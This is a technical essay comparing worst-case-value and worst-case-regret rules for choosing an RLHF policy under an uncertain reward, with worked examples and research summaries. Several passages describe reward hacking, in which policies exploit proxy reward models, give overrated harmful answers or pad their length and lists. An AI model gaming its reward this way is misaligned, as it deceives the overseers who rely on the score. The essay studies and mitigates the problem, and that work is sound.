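# Worst-case value or worst-case regret: choosing an RLHF policy when the reward is uncertain

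## Choosing one policy before the reward is known

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining on a great deal of text teaches the model to continue text well, and RLHF then pushes it towards answers that people like better. The effect can be large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters with RLHF to one of 175 billion without comparable training.

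In RLHF, developers optimise a score that stands in for what people want. Nobody knows how large the score's errors are or where they occur, but developers must still choose one model. One rule is to choose the model whose reward is highest in its worst plausible case (worst-case value). Another is to choose the model whose worst plausible shortfall is smallest, measured against the best that could have been achieved if the true reward had been known (worst-case regret). The two rules can lead to different choices even when there are only two possible responses.

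### From comparisons to a policy

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the complete answer. A policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response to each prompt. A language model is a policy, so the same prompt sent twice can get two different answers.

The standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lay it out, starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It produces pairs of responses to many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $\hat r(x,y)$. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry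 model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the network until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible under the formula. (Only the difference between two scores enters it, so comparisons leave a constant undetermined.)

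The last stage is policy optimisation. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. In practice, an algorithm samples responses from the current model, scores them, and shifts probability towards those with better scores. In theory, the objective also has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

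The score $\hat r$ is the proxy reward. The true reward is the score that would correctly represent what users want, and nobody observes it directly.

### What happens when training trusts the proxy

If a policy trains for long enough against a proxy reward, that reward may keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. People had often seen this over-optimisation before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. The experiment treats the gold score as the true reward, so they could measure the true reward at every point of training.

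They optimised each proxy in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way the gold score climbed, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

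with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $\log d = a/b - 1$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned next to nothing. The KL penalty did less than one might hope. In these runs it acted like stopping early, and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the start (Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings).

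Those results came from models of the GPT-3 generation, but the hump has since appeared in quite different set-ups. Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Where the KL constraint was loose, performance often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. An obvious remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers, refit the reward model and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on small models. Over-optimisation shrank, but the gains flattened after three rounds for most variants, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

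Each extra comparison adds little true reward, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). In the paper's theoretical model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results closely fitted the predicted dependence on $M$. Over that range, $M$ grows 500-fold while $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by about 40%. In all four of these studies, however, a model did the judging, and Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

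The decline is common but not guaranteed, although a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, calls it "a structural guarantee". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks every pair of responses correctly, so picking the top-scoring response does no harm. Random error need not cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The true reward then still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly than the proxy suggests, because selecting on the proxy also selects for noise. For the true reward to fall, the errors must grow or become concentrated among the responses that optimisation favours.

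### Accurate on its data, and still a bad guide

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks the way people do. But accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy could yield policies of quite different quality. Slow training may be part of the reason. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

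The more serious possibility is that the reward model is accurate on its data but the policy that maximises it is bad. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) is a mathematical study of when this can happen, and a LessWrong post by co-author Lukas summarises the argument. Low error on the training distribution constrains the reward model only where that distribution has some weight. Elsewhere the scores can be almost anything, and optimisation pushes the policy towards high scores wherever they occur. The post's example is a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers come in countless styles, and some, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, will hardly ever occur in the training data. A reward model can score such an answer highly with almost no increase in its measured error, and the policy may then learn to give it.

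The KL penalty may not prevent this, even though it ties the policy to a reference model that almost never writes that way, because the exact solution depends exponentially on the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives the harmful answer one chance in a million, so the answer appears in about one comparison in 500,000 for that prompt. Suppose also that the reward model gives every other answer the same score. If the harmful answer's mistaken score exceeds the others by $14\lambda$, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's relative weight by $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, and the model gives it more than half the time.

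The paper's theorem on RLHF is the general version. Suppose that every prompt has some response that is bad under the true reward and sufficiently improbable under the reference policy. Then a reward model can predict choices on the reference policy's own responses to within any chosen error, and the policy that maximises its reward with a KL penalty can still have high regret. (Regret there is on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for the worst possible policy; everything below uses plain differences in reward.) A low enough training error does restore a guarantee. Without the KL penalty, though, the required error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest prompt and response in the data, and a language model can write so many responses that this error is too small to achieve.

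This is a worst-case result, as the post acknowledges. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, however unlikely real training is to find that model. How much of the observed failure of RLHF comes from such reward models remains an open question. The theorem does establish that many reward functions fit the comparisons well, and that some of them disagree badly about the best policy.

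### The ambiguity set and the order of moves

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model returns a number with no indication of how far to trust it. The developer therefore has to represent that uncertainty separately. One way is to use an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$, the set of reward functions that the developer considers plausible when choosing the policy.

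The set may be a short list. Developers sometimes train several reward models on the same task, and each member of such an ensemble can count as one plausible reward. Or it may be everything within a certain distance of the proxy, which is how Wang, Liu and Blanchet define it. For each prompt they collect the scores of all possible responses into one long vector and admit every vector $r(x)$ with

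$$\lVert r(x) - \hat r(x)\rVert_p \le \delta$$

The number $\delta$ is the budget. With $p = 1$ the distance is the sum of the changes to the individual scores. Take two responses with proxy scores 3 and 2. A budget of 0 means believing the proxy outright. With a budget of 1 the true scores could be level, for instance at 2.5 each, and with anything above 1 the set includes rewards under which the second response is the better one. (Wang, Liu and Blanchet begin from a population of users with different rewards, but since expected reward is linear, only the average over users enters the calculation.)

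However the set $\mathcal U$ arises, the developer knows it and commits to one policy before the true reward takes effect. That reward may be any member of $\mathcal U$, and the policy can't change in response. The policy can be random, in which case the developer fixes the probabilities in advance. The worst case is then the reward in $\mathcal U$ that is worst for those probabilities, determined before the model draws a response.

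Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ when the reward function is $r$, and $\Pi$ for the class of policies the developer may choose from. The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest $J_r(\pi)$ over the ambiguity set, and the maximin rule picks the policy for which it is highest:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \min_{r\in\mathcal U}\; J_r(\pi)$$

Regret under a given reward is the value of the hindsight-best policy, the one the developer would have chosen from $\Pi$ knowing that reward, minus the value of the policy actually chosen. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

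$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \max_{r\in\mathcal U}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'\in\Pi} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big]$$

The inner maximum sits inside the maximum over $r$, so the benchmark $\pi'$ changes with the reward while $\pi$ stays put.

### Two responses, two rewards

Take a single prompt with two possible responses, A and B, and an ambiguity set of two reward functions. Under reward 1, A scores 10 and B scores 4. Under reward 2, A scores 1 and B scores 2.

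Suppose first that the policy must give one response every time. A earns at least 1 and B at least 2, so maximin picks B. A response's regret is how far it falls short of the better response under the same reward. A's regret is 0 under reward 1 and $2 - 1 = 1$ under reward 2. B's regret is $10 - 4 = 6$ under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2. Minimax regret picks A because its largest regret is 1, compared with 6 for B.

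Now allow mixing, and let $p$ be the probability of A. The policy's expected reward is

$$10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p \ \text{ under reward 1,} \qquad p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p \ \text{ under reward 2.}$$

The expression $2-p$ is the smaller of the two for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so it is the worst-case value. It is largest at $p = 0$, so even when mixing is allowed, maximin still picks B outright, with a guaranteed reward of 2.

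For regret the hindsight benchmarks are 10 and 2, since no mixture can beat the better of the two responses once the reward is known. Subtracting gives

$$10 - (4+6p) = 6(1-p) \ \text{ under reward 1,} \qquad 2 - (2-p) = p \ \text{ under reward 2.}$$

Raising $p$ lowers the regret under reward 1 and increases it under reward 2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting $6(1-p) = p$ gives $p = 6/7$ and a worst-case regret of $6/7$, or about 0.86.

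| Policy | Value, reward 1 | Value, reward 2 | Worst-case value | Regret, reward 1 | Regret, reward 2 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Always A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A with probability 6/7 | 9.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A language model can carry out the mixture without any added mechanism, because it already samples its responses. About six in seven users who send this prompt would get A, and the rest would get B.

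## The case for judging a policy by its worst-case value

In the two-response example, maximin always gives B, although A might be worth 10. Defenders of the choice start from what the developer knows: both rewards are plausible, nobody has a probability for either, and only B earns at least 2 under both. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed the rule between 1939 and 1950, had this kind of ignorance in mind. In a passage quoted by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, he calls such a solution reasonable, in general, when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". (Wald minimised the largest loss, which amounts to maximising the smallest utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler credit the regret rule to Leonard Savage and keep it separate.)

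### Why a cautious agent might accept the axioms

In a 1989 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler asked which principles of choice lead to a rule like Wald's. They begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. With either urn, people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

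No single probability fits these preferences. Let $q$ be the chance of black in urn B. Someone who would rather bet on black in A than on black in B must think $q < 1/2$, but someone who would rather bet on red in A than on red in B must think $q > 1/2$. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information to settle on one value of $q$, so they keep a set of values and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If $q$ could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, black and red in urn B each have a worst-case chance of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for either colour in urn A.

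The formal theory ranks acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. For RLHF, the act is the policy, the state is the true reward function, and the utility is $J_r(\pi)$. Most of the axioms are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that does at least as well as another in every state must rank at least as high.

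The other two axioms concern hedging. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and bets on black in urn B after heads and on red after tails. This mixture has a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while each bet alone has a worst-case chance of 0.3. The ordinary independence axiom rules out preferring the mixture to its parts. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a constant act, one whose result is the same in every state and so provides no hedge. They add uncertainty aversion, which means that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

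Their theorem is that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it orders acts by

$$V(f) = \min_{P\in C}\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[u(f)\big]$$

for some utility $u$ and some closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions over the states.

This is limited support for maximin, because the theorem doesn't determine the size of $C$. If $C$ contains one distribution, the formula is ordinary expected utility, which satisfies every axiom. Under Wald's rule, the opposite extreme, $C$ contains every distribution, including those that put all the weight on a single state, so the lowest expectation is the result in the worst state. The axioms therefore make caution coherent but don't determine how much of it to have. One advantage of ranking acts by $V(f)$ is that it depends only on the act and on $C$, so adding a third policy to the list never reverses the order of two others.

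### A floor under the outcome

What a developer gets from the criterion is a guarantee. If the true reward $r^*$ belongs to the ambiguity set, then

$$J_{r^*}(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal U} J_r(\pi)$$

for any policy, and maximin picks the policy for which the right-hand side is highest. The guarantee needs no prior over the rewards, and no calculation of what other policies would have earned.

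The worst-case value matters most when some outcomes are intolerable. Suppose A's score under reward 2 in the two-response example is $-100$ rather than 1. Maximin still always gives B, with a worst-case value of 2. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ still has regret $6(1-p)$ under reward 1, but its regret under reward 2 becomes $102p$. Minimax regret picks $p = 1/18$, where the two are equal. One user in eighteen would then get an answer that may be a disaster, and the expected reward could fall to about $-3.7$. A defender of maximin would call this a bad trade, since always giving B avoids the disaster and forgoes at most 6.

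The guarantee covers expected reward, which averages over prompts and sampled responses, so a policy can meet the floor and still occasionally give a terrible answer. The guarantee also holds only if the true reward lies in the set.

### Ensembles and the effective reward

In RLHF, the worst-case approach is usually called pessimism. The developer lowers the reward model's scores where it has little data, so that training is less likely to favor responses that the reward model overrates.

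The early versions used ensembles of reward models. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores in 2023: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises responses the models disagree about. The two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, meaning high proxy scores without better answers. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar results the same year, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-$n$ sampling, but found that ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Models trained in similar ways can share a mistake. If all of them overrate long answers, the ensemble is an ambiguity set that excludes the true reward, so the minimum is also too high and the variance does not reflect the error.

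Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules come from one formula. Take a single prompt and response, and let $p$ be a probability distribution over its score $r$. Now imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

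This is a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which maximises worst-case value over a set of distributions. To solve it, define a version of $p$ that tilts towards low scores, $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, with $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$$

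A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and what remains is the effective reward:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation equals $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and the formula reduces to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

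This is the variance rule with the multiple fixed at $1/2\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean because the penalty keeps the adversary close to $p$. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, $\tilde r$ falls to the lowest score that $p$ allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 4 and the other two score it $-1$. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4. All ten models score a second response 2.5, so its effective reward is 2.5 for every $\beta$. The first response's effective reward depends on $\beta$ as follows.

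| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

The disputed response has the higher mean, but the other response has the higher effective reward once $\beta$ drops below about 4.8, so two dissenting models in ten can reverse the ranking. In the bottom row, the normal approximation gives $-5$, although no model scored the response below $-1$. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but recommend the approximation as a default because small ensembles can't support anything finer. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%.

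The formula is cautious because it puts an adversary into the problem, so it does not prove that a developer ought to be pessimistic. The same paper derives a second formula from a Bayesian model of choice, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, in which disagreement raises the score (to 3.78 in the example, at $\beta = 1$). The theory also does not settle how strong the adversary should be. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy for simplicity, and say that the two need not be equal.

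### One worst case for the whole policy

The ensemble rules take each response's worst score separately. Maximin, as defined in the first section, uses the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole, which can be much less severe. Suppose response C scores 5 and response D scores 1 under one reward function, and the scores are swapped under another. Each response has a minimum of 1, so the ensemble rules value any policy that chooses between them at 1. But a policy that gives each response half the time earns an average of 3 under either reward function. Mixing the responses hedges against uncertainty about the reward, as the coin toss did with Ellsberg's urn, and scoring each response separately misses this benefit.

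Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, built a method, AdvPO, that keeps it. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding $e$, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhang and colleagues treat the embedding as sound and the weights $\phi$ as uncertain. Their ambiguity set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat\phi$, narrow in directions that the training data cover well and wide elsewhere. If $\bar e$ is the policy's average embedding, the worst-case reward over the ellipsoid is

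$$\hat\phi^{\top}\bar e - b\sqrt{\bar e^{\top} M^{-1}\bar e}$$

where $M$ sums up the embeddings in the training data and $b$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. A penalty on each response would instead average the square roots of the individual responses. Uncertainties that point in different directions cancel in $\bar e$ but not in that average, so the penalty on the whole policy is never the larger of the two. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their full objective, which also subtracts the reward of some reference responses (acceptable answers to the same prompts) to avoid excessive pessimism.

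The AdvPO experiments trained models of 7 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences, one for assistant dialogues and one for summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the outputs. Against proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm, AdvPO won 75% of the summary comparisons and lost 18%. On dialogues it won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. Some of that lead came from AdvPO's use of reference responses. When PPO had them too, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39% on summaries, and won 35.5% and lost 25% on dialogues, which is a fairer measure of what pessimism added. AdvPO also beat a per-response penalty built on the same uncertainty estimate, winning 67% and losing 30% on summaries. The per-response version, as described, had no reference responses, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of penalising the policy as a whole.

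### Pessimistic reward models

A developer can also build the pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PET, which starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, best-of-$n$ sampling (with $n = 64$) finds the responses that the current reward model scores highest. An update then lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses, while a second loss term keeps the model in agreement with the human comparisons. A response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. PPO then trains a policy on the finished reward model.

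Xu and colleagues tested PET on the Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. They used a larger language model to judge how often the policy's summary beat the human-written one.

| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the policy collapsed when trained on the ordinary reward model but not when trained on the pessimistic one. The policy trained on the pessimistic model ended at a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with about 9 for ordinary training with the penalty, so distance from the reference policy did not by itself mean bad answers. The result is only slightly better than standard practice, at 40.8% against 40.2%. The gap was wider when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and PPO with its penalty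 scored 91.8. In that task, the judge had also supplied the training labels, so its score was the true reward.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, train the policy and its judge against each other throughout training. In their method, P3O, the judge is a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. The policy learns to win comparisons against a moving average of its own earlier versions. Meanwhile, the preference model learns to lower its estimates of the current policy's chance of winning, but is penalized for departing from the originally fitted model on the kinds of pairs found in the data. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model.

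The experiments tested a 770-million-parameter policy on summarisation and an 8-billion-parameter policy on helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Direct preference optimisation got markedly worse with long training. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, levelled off below the two pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, which kept their gains. In dialogue, REINFORCE ended up formatting nearly every answer as a list, and its answers were 40 to 50% longer than those of the pessimistic methods. It also inflated the length of its summaries, while staying closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than the pessimistic methods did, which suggests that a KL penalty detects this kind of reward hacking poorly.

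The one exception was Nash-EMA, a method that uses a preference model without pessimism. According to the judge, it did about as well on dialogue, and it beat P3O and PRPO head to head. Its answers were long and full of lists, which this judge favored. When the instructions called for concise as well as helpful answers, the pessimistic methods did much better than Nash-EMA. The second result may be right, but the change shows how much the ranking depends on the judge.

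These experiments support pessimism more directly than they support maximin. PET and the final version of AdvPO measure a policy's reward relative to reference responses, and P3O and PRPO measure the policy's chance of beating an opponent. None of these four methods maximises the plain worst-case value $\min_r J_r(\pi)$.

### Too much caution, or too wide a set

Critics say that maximin gives up too much. In the two-response example, it picks B over A, although B gains only 1 under reward 2 and loses 6 under reward 1. It would still pick B if A scored 1,000 under reward 1, because only the worst case counts. Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are similar. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop from 40.8% to 36.0% in their own table to over-pessimism, because the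 reward model was already cautious and the KL penalty then excluded good policies a second time.

The best reply is that the ambiguity set is often at fault. Gupta and colleagues give an example with three responses. In the data, the first always beats the second, and neither is compared with the third. Suppose the ambiguity set allows every possible result for the missing comparisons, and a policy is judged by its worst-case win rate against any opponent. A policy that never gives the third response can lose every time to an opponent that always does, and a policy that always gives it can lose every time to the first response. To guarantee the highest possible win rate, 25%, the policy must give the untested response half the time, which is odd for a cautious rule. If the opponent may use only responses that the data cover, always giving the first response guarantees 50%. The problem arises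 with pairwise preferences. With reward scores, pessimism lowers the untested response's score, so the policy avoids it. In small tabular games, Gupta and colleagues confirmed that restricting the opponent helps. In the language-model experiments, they set the restriction's weight to zero because the reference policy was already close to the policy that had produced the data.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula allows a similar reply for the two-response example. Let $s$ be the probability of reward 2, and suppose the developer is sure only that $s$ is at most $q$. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ then expects

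$$(1-s)(4+6p) + s(2-p) = 4 - 2s + p\,(6-7s)$$

This falls as $s$ rises, so the worst case is $s = q$, and maximin always gives A when $q$ is below $6/7$ and B when it is above. Wald's version gives B because it allows $q = 1$. A developer who finds B absurdly timid probably doesn't believe that reward 2 could be that likely, and can restrict the set $C$ accordingly. Doing so requires a judgement about probabilities, which Wald's rule was meant to avoid.

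The data can also set the width. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) compute a separate margin of error for each response from the pattern of comparisons, wider where comparisons are few, and subtract it from the estimated reward. They prove that the resulting set contains the true reward with high probability, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the responses. This condition is hard to meet for language models, because most of the responses they could write never appear in any comparison. In a grid-world game, the method earned 6.9% more than ordinary direct preference optimisation and broke 73% fewer constraints. On a small language model, a simpler reweighting based on the same idea left preference accuracy unchanged at 58%.

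A narrower set makes maximin less conservative, but it also makes the true reward more likely to fall outside the set, where the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. The reply also covers only cases in which someone drew the set carelessly. If reward 2 might be true and the developer has no grounds for any bound on its probability, there is no justification for removing it from the set, and maximin still gives up 6 under reward 1 to secure 1 under reward 2.

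## The case for judging a policy by its worst-case regret

Leonard Savage proposed the regret rule in 1951. According to Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, he was responding to the apparent conservatism of Wald's rule. Regan and Boutilier (2012) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that Savage did not endorse the rule himself. The case for it comes mostly from people who took it up later. They object to choices like maximin's B in the two-response example. Someone who finds both rewards plausible has reason to mind the larger of the two possible losses more, even though B does better under the reward where that loss occurs than under the other.

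The economist Charles Manski applied this kind of reasoning to treatment choice, where a planner must decide who gets a treatment when the data don't show whether it helps. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites his work and gives job training as an example. Motivated people may be more likely both to enrol and to earn well. If nobody recorded their motivation, the data may only put bounds on how much the training itself affects earnings.

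Suppose training changes a person's yearly earnings by anything from −\$1,000 to +\$3,000. A planner using maximin trains nobody, because training might do harm. If the planner instead trains a share $p$ of the applicants, the regret per applicant is at most $1000p$ when training harms and at most $3000(1-p)$ when it helps. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 3/4$. The worst-case regret is then \$750, compared with \$1,000 for training everyone and \$3,000 for training no one. A planner using minimax regret therefore trains three quarters of the applicants, chosen by lottery. In general, if the effect could be anywhere from $-L$ to $+U$, the share is $U/(L+U)$. Switching from B to A in the two-response example changes the reward by $-1$ or $+6$, which gives the $6/7$ found earlier.

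### A limit on the shortfall

Regan and Boutilier apply the rule to decisions made over time. They use a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states as someone takes actions, and each action in each state earns a reward. They assume the developer knows how the system moves but not the rewards, because people find it very hard to put exact numbers on their preferences.

They describe a policy by a vector $f$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the vector $r$ lists the rewards, the policy's value is $r\cdot f$. The definition of minimax regret then splits into three steps:

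$$R(f,r) = \max_{g}\; r\cdot g - r\cdot f, \qquad MR(f) = \max_{r\in\mathcal U} R(f,r), \qquad MMR = \min_{f}\, MR(f)$$

The first is the regret of $f$ under one reward, where $g$ is the best policy in hindsight. In the second, an adversary picks the reward, and in the third, the developer picks the policy.

If the chosen policy has a worst-case regret of $m$ and the true reward belongs to the ambiguity set, no policy beats it by more than $m$. In the two-response example, that limit is about 0.86 for the 6/7 mixture and 6 for always giving B. Maximin guarantees a minimum value, but the developer can't tell from it whether some other policy would have done far better. A low $m$ doesn't ensure a good outcome, though, since every policy might do badly.

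The developer can also use the bound to decide when to stop investigating. Learning the true reward would let the developer switch to the best policy for it, which would gain at most $m$. If $m = 0$, the policy is optimal under every reward in the set, so the remaining uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. A worst-case value, whether high or low, doesn't show how much the developer could gain by learning the true reward.

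### Why the worst regret is hard to find

Suppose each entry of $r$ has its own lower and upper bound, so the ambiguity set is a box. The frequencies in $f$ are never negative, so a policy's value is lowest when every entry of $r$ is at its lower bound. Maximin therefore reduces to solving an ordinary decision problem with those lower bounds as the rewards.

The regret adversary must choose a reward and a rival policy together. Against a given rival $g$, the most damaging reward is high wherever $g$ visits more often than $f$ and low wherever $g$ visits less often. But changing the reward may change the best rival, which in turn changes the most damaging reward. For a fixed $f$, regret is a convex function of $r$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. With 50 unknown rewards, the box has $2^{50}$ corners, about a thousand trillion, and no simple rule identifies the one with the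 highest regret.

Theory confirms the difficulty. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Bitar (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*, cites a proof that minimax regret is strongly NP-hard for linear objectives whose coefficients lie in a box. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that merely evaluating the worst-case regret of one given decision can be NP-hard, for a class of simple piecewise-linear losses where the worst-case loss remains easy to compute. There are solvable exceptions, including some problems of resource allocation and inventory management. A single prompt is also an easier case. Once someone knows the reward, the best policy gives the top-scoring response, so the adversary has only as many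 rivals to try as there are responses. (A later section describes a method for RLHF built on worst-case regret.)

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm avoids listing all the corners by keeping a short list of reward-and-rival pairs. A master problem finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against the pairs on the list. A subproblem then searches all rewards and rivals for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is larger than the master problem found, the algorithm adds the pair to the list and repeats; otherwise, the policy is optimal.

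The algorithm solves the two-response example in two rounds. It starts with reward 2 and the rival "always B". Regret against this pair is $p$, so the master problem gives $p = 0$, with a worst-case regret of 0 for the list so far. The subproblem then gives a larger regret, because always giving B has a regret of 6 under reward 1, where the rival is "always A". With both pairs on the list, the master problem minimizes the larger of $p$ and $6(1-p)$, which gives $p = 6/7$. The subproblem gives no regret above $6/7$, so the algorithm stops.

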